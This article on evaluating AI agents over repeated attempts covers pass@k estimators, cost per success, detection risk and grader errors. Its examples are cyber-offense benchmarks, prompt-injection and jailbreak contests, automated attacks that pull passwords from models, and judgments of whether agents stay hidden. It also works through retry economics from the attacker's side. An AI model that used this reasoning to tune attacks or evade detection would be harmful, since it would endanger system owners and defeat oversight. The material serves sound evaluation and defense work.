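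If p is 0.2, 67% is the right answer, but the evaluator doesn't know p. Over many ten-trial tests of a configuration with p = 0.2, the card method averages 67% and the plug-in method averages 59%. The plug-in average is lower because the at-least-once rate rises steeply when p is small and then levels off, so an unlucky test lowers the estimate by more than a lucky one raises it.

The 2024 τ-bench paper by Yao and colleagues gives a matching estimator for the every-time rate, C(c, k) / C(n, k). For this rate, the plug-in estimate tends to be too high rather than too low. With eight successes in ten trials and k = 5, the plug-in method gives 33% and the card method gives 22%.

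*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the plug-in method for its every-time rates because the card method gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. With the plug-in method, a task that a model passed in 19 of 20 trials counts as 0.95^20, or 36%. This raises Kimi-K3's published rate to 17.6%, compared with the 13.4% of tasks (68 of 507) on which it passed all 20 trials. Claude Opus 5's published rate of 47.5% matches its raw rate, 241 of 507. The plug-in method would give that result only if there were almost no tasks that Opus passed nearly every time but not always, so the published column may mix the two methods. The every-time rates below use the raw counts.

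An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With ten trials and k = 5, the estimate is 0% after no successes, 50% after one and 78% after two. For a configuration with p = 0.2, the standard error is 29 percentage points. Averaging over 100 tasks like this reduces it to 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 points for the mean success rate from the same trials.

The *Hierarchical Statistical Framework* gives an exact formula for this standard error, but it depends on the unknown p. If the evaluator substitutes the observed share, a task that the agent fails in all ten trials gets a standard error of zero, the same flaw as in the textbook interval for p. For a single configuration, converting the Wilson interval for p is safer. Two successes in ten trials give an interval of 6% to 51% for one attempt. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^5 to each end gives 25% to 97% for five attempts.

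### Why the mean doesn't determine the at-least-once rate

Recall that two agents with the same mean can have very different at-least-once rates if their successes are spread differently over the tasks. Four invented agents show how wide the gap can be and how it affects rankings:

| Chance of success per attempt | Mean success rate | At least once in 10 | Every time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.3 on every task | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
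| B: 0.6 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 30% | 50% | 0.3% |
| C: 1 on 30% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| D: 0.1 on every task | 10% | 65% | practically 0% |

An agent with a mean success rate of 30% can have an at-least-once rate anywhere from 30% to 97% over ten attempts. The at-least-once rate is highest when every task is equally hard for the agent, and it equals the mean when repeated attempts at the same task always give the same result. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the at-least-once rate for each task and then average those estimates.

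Rankings can reverse for the same reason. On a single attempt, agent C scores 30% and agent D scores 10%. When one success in three attempts is enough, C still leads by 30% to 27%, but with four attempts D leads by 34% to 30%. Retries raise an agent's score only on tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### Measured gaps and changes of rank

Thinkingbox, the benchmark used in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, shows large reversals of this kind. The table lists five of the 18 models, with their ranks among all 18 in brackets.

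| Model | Mean success rate | At least once in 20 | Every time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% (1st) | 79.1% (9th) | 47.5% (1st) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% (2nd) | 91.1% (2nd) | 25.2% (3rd) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% (5th) | 71.0% (11th) | 45.6% (2nd) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% (6th) | 93.9% (1st) | 13.4% (7th) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% (7th) | 89.3% (3rd) | 7.5% (9th) |

Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same mean, but Kimi-K3 was much less consistent across trials of the same task. Astra solved 231 tasks in every trial, failed 147 in every trial, and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks and failed every trial on only 31. The gap in their at-least-once rates is too large to be explained by luck, with 95% intervals of 67% to 75% for Astra and 92% to 96% for Kimi-K3.

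Some of the variation comes from the test itself. Another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently each time, so 20 trials of a task are 20 slightly different conversations. Every tested model faced the same simulated customer, but some may handle changes in wording better than others.

The at-least-once criterion can also hide the effect of training. The study trained Qwen3.8-27B further on tasks outside the benchmark, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs. The model's mean success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The *Hierarchical Statistical Framework* compared how often the two versions succeeded at least once in several attempts. With five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable.

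The likely explanation is that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A user who asks once would notice a nine-point improvement, but one who could retry 20 times would gain little.

Retries can also let a much cheaper model catch up. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 250 tasks. In each task, the agent had to find and repair security flaws planted in a real software project, without knowing what the flaws were, where they were or how many there were. A repair passed only if it blocked the attacks and left the program's normal functions working. Each agent had four attempts per task.

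| Agent | Mean success rate | At least once in 4 | Solved all 4 times | Mixed results | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 tasks | 66 tasks | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 tasks | 44 tasks | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 tasks | 92 tasks | $0.04 |

DeepSeek trails Astra by 6.6 points on the mean but leads by 0.8 points when one success in four attempts is enough. That lead is two tasks out of 250, which is too small to show that DeepSeek is better, and it comes entirely from the 100 tasks that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published. On the 150 they kept private, both agents solved 74.7% at least once. There is stronger evidence that three more attempts were enough to close the gap. Mistral Large 4 ranked eighth of 11 on the mean and last on the at-least-once criterion.

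Comparing agents at the same number of attempts also ignores cost. Four attempts by DeepSeek cost about 16 cents, while a single attempt by Astra costs $3.87 and succeeds 64.2% of the time. For someone with a fixed budget who can tell when a repair works, DeepSeek is a better choice than Astra on these tasks.

Combining agents also raises coverage. The three agents with the highest means together repaired 226 tasks at least once, compared with 198 for the best single agent. But the three had 12 attempts per task between them, while the single agent had four, so eight more attempts by the best agent would probably have closed part of the gap.

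Even with only two attempts, the at-least-once criterion can make weak evidence look like firm findings. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android applications. The agents attacked either through a malicious app on the victim's phone or from outside with an ordinary user account. In half the tests, they could read the application's source code. Hidden checks determined whether an attack broke one of the application's security rules, for example by changing the phone's recorded location.

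This made 250 configurations, each of which ran twice and counted as a success if either run worked. By that criterion, 77 (30.8%) succeeded. Of these reported successes, 47 worked in both runs and 30, nearly two-fifths, worked in only one. The mean success rate across all runs was 24.8%, and 18.8% of configurations succeeded both times.

Which agent leads also depends on the criterion. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded at least once in 19 configurations and GPT-5.5 in 18. But GPT-5.5 had more successful runs in total, 30 against 29, and succeeded twice in more configurations, 12 against 10. These differences could easily be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two agents.

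Some kinds of attack were much more repeatable than others. When the first run of a malicious-app attack succeeded, the second also succeeded in 27 of 41 cases, compared with 20 of 22 for attacks from outside. Repeatability varied even more between applications. In the note-saving application wallabag, 19 of the 20 successful configurations worked both times, while in the messaging application Nextcloud Talk, only one of eight did.

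When an agent succeeds in only one of two runs, its capability may be intermittent, but Zhang and colleagues traced a minority of these cases to something outside the agent's control, such as a refusal by the model's provider or a change in network settings. Runs before and after a network change are not trials of the same configuration.

When both runs of a configuration succeeded, they exploited the same weakness in 42 of the 44 cases that Zhang and colleagues could check. The number of successful runs therefore overstates the number of different flaws found.

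### Reading a small published count

Evaluators often run ten attempts and publish only the number that succeeded. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. In the May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

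The counts mean different things for an attacker with one attempt and an attacker with ten:

| Result | 95% interval for one attempt | Same interval converted to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 68% to over 99.9% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 98% to over 99.9% |

The success rate for a single attempt seems to have doubled, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 72. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split between them at least this unevenly 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to reliably detect a real change from 30% to 60%.

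The change hardly matters for ten attempts. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, the chance of finishing at least once rises from 97% to 99.99%. The April result already showed that an attacker with ten attempts would probably succeed on this network. The card method gives 100% in both cases, because the only possible hand of ten cards contains all the successes. A converted interval is more informative when k equals n.

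GPT-5.5's three successes in ten match Mythos Preview's April result, but equal counts are no more conclusive than unequal ones. The interval for the difference between the two models runs from −40 to 40 points, so either could be far better than the other.

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is more than half. The success count of three in ten doesn't show this partial progress.

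A first success is easier to interpret than a higher count. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that no model had done so before, including the earlier Mythos version. The successes show that the newer version can finish the attack, but not that the older one couldn't, since even ten straight failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

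More attempts would narrow all these intervals, but only for the network tested. A model could do much better or worse on a different network.

### Estimating beyond the attempts actually run

An evaluator who has run ten trials may want to know what an attacker could do with 100. The card method doesn't work here, because nobody can draw 100 cards from a set of ten. The evaluator has to assume something about the tasks the agent failed every time, because those are the ones it might solve with more attempts.

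Tasks with a very low p barely affect the mean but can account for most of the at-least-once rate. If an agent has p = 0.01 on every task, its mean is 1%, but it will solve 63% of the tasks at least once in 100 attempts. With only ten trials per task, it would fail all ten on 90% of the tasks, and those would look the same as impossible tasks.

The results of Zhang and colleagues show how little a few trials reveal about such cases. Recall that 47 configurations succeeded twice, 30 succeeded once and 173 never did. Two very different groups of 250 configurations would produce these numbers on average:

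- **Group A** has 82 configurations with p of about 0.76 and 168 that can never succeed.
- **Group B** has 79 configurations with p of about 0.77, another 100 with p = 0.01, and 71 that can never succeed.

| Attempts | Group A, at least one success | Group B, at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 33% | 35% |
| 100 | 33% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 72% |

Two runs per configuration are too few to determine which group is closer to the truth, however the results are analyzed. Ten runs would help, because about ten of the 100 weak configurations in group B would succeed at least once. But most configurations with p = 0.001 would still fail all ten, so the same problem would return at 1,000 attempts.

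Evaluators sometimes extrapolate from the attempts they have made to predict results with more attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, every attempt multiplies the chance that it has failed so far by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, that chance halves each time. Across a whole benchmark, the share of tasks still unsolved falls more slowly because the easy tasks are solved first and the remaining ones are harder.

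How quickly the share of unsolved tasks falls depends on how many tasks have p close to zero. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the expected share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If low values are more common, the share may fall in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. If some tasks are impossible, the share eventually levels off at the proportion of tasks that are impossible.

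Over the first few attempts, these curves can look much alike. Extending one assumes that the pattern holds for tasks too hard for the trials to have measured. A smooth fit over the first ten attempts does little to support that assumption. The *Hierarchical Statistical Framework* doesn't address this problem, but cites work by Dewasurendra on confidence intervals for the at-least-once rate and on what can't be determined beyond the number of trials run.

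Measuring an at-least-once rate over more attempts often takes fewer new trials than it seems. A task that an agent has solved once still counts as solved when the number of attempts increases, so only the unsolved tasks need more trials. To measure Kimi-K3's at-least-once rate over 100 attempts, an evaluator could run 80 more trials on each of the 31 tasks it never solved. That takes at most 2,480 trials, compared with 40,560 for all 507 tasks. The extra trials should not be included in the mean success rate, because they cover only the hardest tasks.

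If more trials are too expensive, an evaluator can calculate the result under several assumptions about the unsolved tasks and report the range, since a single extrapolated figure would hide the uncertainty. For the configurations in the table, the evaluator would report that 100 attempts might succeed on anywhere from 33% to at least 57% of them.

### More attempts or longer attempts

An agent that fails may need another attempt or more time in the same attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by defining PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use at most T rounds of interaction with its environment. They estimate it with the card method, separately for each value of T.

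One of their examples is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the director's name before it can search for their nationality. With one search per attempt, it can't do both, so more attempts won't help unless it already knows part of the answer or guesses correctly. Allowing two searches per attempt makes the task possible.

Suppose a task takes at least eight rounds, and an attempt with at least ten rounds succeeds 20% of the time, with no benefit from going beyond ten. An evaluator with 100 rounds to spend could divide them in several ways:

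| Attempts | Rounds per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 20 | 67% |

With five rounds the agent never has time to finish, and with 20 it wastes half of each attempt. Zhai and colleagues compare the benefit of doubling the attempts with that of adding one round to each, but these changes can add very different numbers of rounds. Starting from ten attempts of five rounds, doubling the attempts adds 50 rounds, while adding one round to each attempt adds only ten. An evaluator with a fixed number of rounds would find it more useful to compare combinations that use the same total.

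Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with limits from zero to five rounds, running each question 64 times at each limit. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, results stopped improving after two rounds. They also trained a version of the model with reinforcement learning and compared it with the original on 100 questions where the second search depended on the first. The two versions were about equal with one attempt, but over 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the trained version solved 81 questions and the original solved 77.

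Zhai and colleagues conclude that training gave the agent new capabilities. On business tasks, by contrast, training raised Qwen3.8-27B's mean score but made little difference to whether it succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. However, the evidence for Zhai and colleagues' conclusion is weak. The trained version solved five questions that the original never solved, but it also failed every attempt at one that the original did solve. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. The original's 64 failures on each of the five questions also only show that its success rate on each is probably below 4.6%, so it might have solved some of them with more attempts.

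A token limit that suits one model may be too low for another. The Decoder describes an AISI chart of progress on The Last Ones against the number of tokens used. Older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, while the newest models are still advancing rapidly after a million tokens. Stopping a newer model where GPT-4o levels off could make it fail every attempt at an attack it could finish with more tokens, and retries under the same limit wouldn't reveal that the limit was the cause.

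## When retrying until success is a realistic threat

The at-least-once rate suits an attacker who can repeat an attempt until it works and needs only one success. This *retry-until-success threat model* makes five assumptions:

- Attempts are cheap.
- A failed attempt leaves the target unchanged.
- Failures don't lead to detection or punishment.
- The attacker can recognize a success.
- Attempts don't all fail for the same reason.

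Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer may meet all five conditions, but someone trying to break into a closely watched bank may meet only the first, in which case the at-least-once rate will exaggerate the danger.

### What one success costs

Irregular proposes reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all trials divided by the number that succeeded. This equals the average cost of a trial divided by p, the chance that a trial succeeds. Irregular gives two example challenges from its tests of a leading model. One involved a misused cryptographic scheme, and the other involved moving between machines in a network and exploiting a flaw that was already public.

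| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network movement and a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford the $224 that a success costs, even though the model succeeds in only 1.7% of attempts. The network challenge has the higher success rate, but a success there costs four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is low but the cost of a success is manageable.

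The expected cost is an average, so an attacker who budgets exactly that much may still fail. At a 1.7% success rate, $224 pays for about 59 attempts, and there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 175 attempts, or about $670. For the network challenge, it takes 71 attempts, or about $2,850. When p is small, the budget for a 95% chance is about three times the expected cost, for the same reason that 3/n approximates the upper bound on p after n failures.

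A cost estimate based on very few successes is also imprecise. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, the 95% interval for p would run from 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost could be from about $200 to $5,400.

Failed runs account for most of the expense. In the network challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average, while many failed runs continued to the 1,000-step limit. An attacker could stop runs sooner. If stopping every run at $14 lost a quarter of the successes, the success rate would fall to 3.1%, but the expected cost per success would be at most $450, less than half of Irregular's figure.

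When an agent searches for unknown flaws, the cost per success depends heavily on what counts as a success. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but the paper notes that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the cost per finding was about $500, but finding the most serious flaw took the full $20,000.

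Reported costs usually cover only part of what an attacker would spend. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending agents, counts the model's tokens and paid lookups of internet records. It includes the price of every lookup, even those answered from a saved copy, so the cost doesn't depend on what earlier runs had saved. But it leaves out servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing results. The study also stops any run that exceeds a spending cap and counts it as a failure, so a different cap could change both the success rate and the cost.

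Irregular lists several limits of its cost measure. A skilled group with good tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and an attacker who can't build a comparable harness will pay more. Prices also fall. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly or reporting token counts alongside dollars. Active defenses on a live system can change the chance of success and its cost. When detection has serious consequences or a failure prevents another attempt, Irregular considers the probability of success more important than the cost.

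Irregular also sells evaluations, so its business would benefit from its argument that spending on evaluation should be proportional to the damage an attack could do. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes Irregular as a vendor and used 50 of its hacking challenges to test Beam. Anyone can check the cost calculation, given the number of runs, their total cost and the number of successes.

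If no trial succeeds, the expected cost per success is undefined. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the cost of getting around a model's safeguards, uses such results to set a lower bound on the expected cost. After n failures, the chance of success per trial is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. For Irregular's two tasks, the lower bounds are about $3,300 and 67 cents.

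### When failures attract attention

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, for example because the defenders notice it and lock the attacker out. An attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | p = 0.02 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
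|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 75% |

With no risk of detection, even an attacker with p = 0.02 eventually succeeds. A 5% risk of detection per failure cuts that attacker's chance of success to 29%, and a 50% risk cuts it to 4%. At 5%, the attacker makes about 14 attempts on average before succeeding or being detected. The at-least-once rate over 100 attempts, which ignores detection, would be 87%.

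Detection also changes the value of defenses that make success rarer. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to trick an email assistant into sending a message its user hadn't asked for. Participants learned how far each attempt had got, and failures carried no penalty. They made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts, of which about 3,000 avoided the defenses and made the assistant send the message. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts when a language model checked incoming emails as when a text classifier did.

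In a contest like this, an attacker who needs five times as many attempts mostly just needs more time. The same defense would be far more effective if failures were risky. If each failure had a 5% chance of ending the campaign, reducing the chance of success per attempt (p) from 0.02 to 0.004 would cut the chance of ever succeeding from 29% to 7%.

The formula counts a success even if the defenders notice it. Some attackers need to stay hidden, because defenders who spot a stolen password can change it. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, ran eight models five times each on 14 hacking tasks and asked three language models to judge whether each run would have given the attacker away. No model both solved the task and stayed hidden in more than 54% of its runs. For an attacker who needs secrecy, p should be the rate of solving the task while staying hidden, which cannot exceed the ordinary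 success rate.

These tests had no real defenders, and Dawson and Wood haven't yet compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts. The prompts also didn't ask the models to be stealthy, so an attacker who did might get better results. The 54% is therefore a poor guide to how often a real security team would catch an agent.

### One guarded target or many easy ones

An attacker who doesn't care which target they break into can tolerate being detected much more often. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02 and half of failed attempts get the attacker locked out of that target. An attacker who retries until they succeed or are locked out has a 4% chance of breaking into any one target. If they can move on after each lockout, they have a 98% chance of breaking into at least one of 100 such targets.

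This calculation assumes that being caught by one target doesn't warn the others. If the targets share warnings, one detection may end the attack on all of them, which brings the chance back toward 4%. The company that provides the attacker's AI model could also end the attack by closing the account. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware avoids that risk.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described a real untargeted campaign in which the attacker used AI tools to break into several organizations' networks and steal their databases of login details. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*, the victims had little in common except a type of firewall that was reachable from the internet. eSecurity Planet's *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit* reports that the attacker repeatedly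 failed when trying to exploit known flaws. The attacker usually moved on from well-defended systems to easier ones.

So this attacker did retry, but mostly by changing targets. For such campaigns, the at-least-once rate over many attempts on one well-defended system is less informative than the success rate across a range of ordinary systems. The cost per success still matters, because failed attempts add to it whichever system they target.

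For a skilled group that wants one particular system, however, Irregular notes that a failed attempt could alert the defenders, cause legal or political trouble, or close that route for good. It suggests that the important measure may then be the chance of success within a few attempts. In the table above, if an attacker faces a 50% risk of detection per failure, improving p from 0.02 to 0.6 raises the chance of ever succeeding from 4% to 75%. With no risk of detection, the same improvement would only save time and money.

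### Whether the target stays the same

Attackers can often practice without being detected. Anthropic ran each search for flaws on a copy of the software in a container with no internet connection, so a failed run could neither alert anyone nor change the original program. An attacker with a copy of a program could do the same, then use only a working attack on the real system. The retry-until-success model fits the search on the copy well. The detection formula better fits the attack on the live system, which may fail because that system may differ from the copy.

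Repeated failures can make some targets harder to attack. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one language model try to manipulate another into breaking a rule, for example by revealing a password. In each contest, the attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see the defender's earlier replies. The defender normally had no memory of earlier attempts. In an experiment on three scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 57% of 54 contests against a defender without this memory and 31% of 54 contests against a defender with it.

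An attacker who retries therefore benefits when the system starts afresh with every visitor. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used one attacking model and few contests. The attacker might also have adapted to the defender's memory, but when Jain and colleagues tried instructions written for a continuing conversation, success against the defender with memory fell to 15%.

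An attacker can also reuse a successful attack if the target hasn't changed. Jain and colleagues replayed each of 62 successful message sequences three times against the model it had originally worked on. The replays succeeded 67% of the time, but only 12% of the time against the other two models, so an attacker who switches targets would usually have to search again. The expected cost per success is calculated as if every success required a new search, so it overstates the cost of repeating an attack, which may be a few cents after a first success that cost $224.

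### Recognizing a success

An attacker gains little from one success in 100 attempts without knowing which attempt succeeded. Software flaws that corrupt a program's memory are easy to confirm, because a standard tool detects them automatically. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them were real. With an automatic check like this, an attacker can run thousands of attempts and read only the reports of those that worked.

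Other results are harder to check. If an agent returns what it claims is a valid password after every attempt, the attacker has to try each one. With p = 0.02, the attacker checks an average of 50 claims per success, so checks at $20 each add $1,000 to the expected cost. Checking passwords against a live system may also attract attention. If it does, a wrong claim is worse for the attacker than an admitted failure.

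Attackers can reduce the cost of checking with the same two-phase design that evaluators use. *AI Security Leaderboard* assumes an attacker who gives each candidate a short test and fully tests only those that pass. If the short test uses three samples, the full test 30, and one candidate in ten passes the short test, an average candidate needs

3 + 0.1 × (30 − 3) = 5.7 samples

instead of 30. The screen can miss weak candidates, but the attacker needs only one that works.

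Agents sometimes find a working answer but don't end with it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce known flaws in ten programs. An agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one, and could submit as many candidates as it liked before its final answer. The researchers counted 220 runs that produced a working input at some point, but only 211 that ended with one. In the other nine, the agent either failed to recognize its success or didn't finish the run properly.

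### When one attempt affects the next

García-Carrasco and colleagues had enough data to see how far real attempts depart from the independence that the at-least-once formula assumes. They tested 12 set-ups of Alibaba's Qwen models, all able to run on a single graphics card, three times on each program, and the agents submitted 3,501 candidates in total.

Of the 340 runs that submitted anything, 48.5% succeeded with the first candidate. The figure is 49.4% without one task on which the agent could test inputs privately before submitting them. Runs that failed the first time succeeded with their second candidate 14.8% of the time. From the third candidate on, the chance of success was about 3% per attempt.

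Thirty-five percent of the runs never produced a working input, including one that submitted 243 candidates. If every candidate had kept a 48.5% chance of working, only about one run in 760 would have failed ten times in a row.

Part of the drop would occur even if attempts didn't affect each other, because agents solve the easy tasks first. But the records of individual runs show that agents also repeated their own mistakes. The 243 candidates for the image program GraphicsMagick were all different files with the same error in their opening bytes, so the program rejected every one before reaching the flawed code.

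Those 243 failures should be counted as one failed run. As independent trials, they would have put an upper bound of 1.2% on the success rate, yet another run of exactly the same set-up succeeded with its eighth file. A third gave up after ten. Across all set-ups, all 13 runs on this program that never corrected the error failed, while 12 of the 16 that avoided it from the start succeeded.

Evaluators should therefore count each fresh run as one trial, however many attempts the agent makes within it. An attacker would probably do better to start a new run than to continue with a stuck agent. On the study's four hardest programs, failed runs used 94% of all tokens, with a median of 7.7 million per run, compared with 1.0 million for successful runs.

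Retrying doesn't help an attacker when the same refusal or fixed obstacle stops every run. The attacker would have to change something, such as the model or the prompt.

Attackers that learn from their failures can become more likely to succeed on later attempts. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, each of three models defended itself in 315 contests against an attacker that learned from the defender's replies. The attackers succeeded on the first attempt in 0%, 0% and 1.0% of contests, and within 15 attempts in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%.

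That increase doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. With a constant 1.0% chance per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 14% of the time, close to the measured 16.8%. Zero successes in 315 first attempts is also compatible with a success rate of about half a percent, which would be enough to produce the other two results.

A smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues provides better evidence. They tested two attackers on three scenarios and gave only one of them a record of its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Each attacker had 15 attempts per contest. The one with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. Three scenarios are few, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testing these defenders with 15 unrelated attempts would have made them look much safer than they are.

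An attacker can also make attempts more varied on purpose. When Anthropic searched for flaws, it told each agent to focus on a different file so that the agents wouldn't find the same flaw hundreds of times. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The three models took part in three times as many contests, so part of the gain came from trying more often.

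*AI Security Leaderboard* raises its estimate of the expected cost when many of an attacker's candidates are nearly the same, because if one fails, the others are likely to fail too. If 100 candidates have only as much variety as 20 independent ones, the estimate goes up fivefold.

### Reporting two rates, or requiring every success

Some reports give a success rate per attempt and another per scenario, because an attacker's success depends heavily on persistence. Reflection AI did this for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The security company Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts to get harmful help in each scenario. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that worked, and the *break rate* is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

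Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any area. Fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios had at least one successful attempt, but most scenarios in the other areas, which included hacking and influence operations, did.

The mean attack success rate and the at-least-once rate do not determine each other. A mean attack success rate of 1% could come from a small weakness in every scenario or from one serious weakness, which the developer might be able to fix.

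Each rate also depends on how the attacker works. Reflection AI explains that its automated attacker deliberately explores many approaches that lead nowhere, which lowers the success rate per attempt without making Beam any safer. The break rate depends on the limit of 200, and more attempts can only raise it. The break rate is more relevant for a model like Beam, because someone who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like without the company noticing. The rate per attempt matters more for a model available only through a company's servers, because the company may notice a long series of failed attempts.

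The every-time rate is the right choice when one failure is enough to cause harm, as is usually the case for a defender. If an assistant resists each attempt at manipulation with probability 0.98, it resists all of 100 independent attempts only 13% of the time, so the attacker's at-least-once rate is 87%. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent security, uses the share of successful attacks as its main measure and adds the every-time rate to test how reliably an agent behaves over repeated trials.

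Some attackers also need every attempt to work. If a group has to break into five sites at once because a failure at any of them would alert the rest, it succeeds with probability p^5. An agent with p = 0.9 would succeed 59% of the time, but one with p = 0.3 only 0.2% of the time. With five tries at a single site and no risk of detection, the weaker agent would succeed 83% of the time.

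## How repeated attempts multiply false successes

When one success in many attempts is enough, one grading error is enough too. A *false success* is a trial that the grader passes although the agent did not show the capability being tested. Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, and the grader wrongly passes each of its trials with probability f. The chance of at least one false success in k trials is

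1 − (1 − f)^k

This is the at-least-once formula with f in place of p. With f = 1%, an incapable agent has a recorded mean success rate of only 1%, but it appears to succeed at least once 18% of the time in 20 trials and 63% of the time in 100.

### Why rare successes are the most doubtful

Suppose an agent succeeds in p = 0.5% of trials and the grader wrongly passes f = 1% of failures. In 1,000 trials, the agent succeeds about five times and the grader also passes about ten of the 995 failures, so about two of every three recorded successes are false. The table keeps f at 1% and varies p.

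| p | Share of recorded successes that are false | Real success at least once in 100 trials | Recorded success at least once in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.005 | 67% | 39% | 78% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 63% |

A 1% error rate hardly matters when an agent succeeds one time in ten, but it makes the recorded result almost useless for judging an agent that succeeds one time in 1,000.

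A first success is more likely to be false if it comes late than if it comes early. Suppose half of all configurations have p = 0.2, the other half can never succeed, and f is still 1%. The first recorded success is false 8% of the time if it comes on the first trial and 78% of the time if it comes on the twentieth, because nearly all the capable configurations would have succeeded by then.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. They had human experts recheck language-model answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of these answers on problems where two attempts were enough to get an accepted answer, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Some of the rejected answers may be lucky guesses, with a correct final answer but broken reasoning. Lucky guesses are false successes only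 if the test is meant to measure reasoning.

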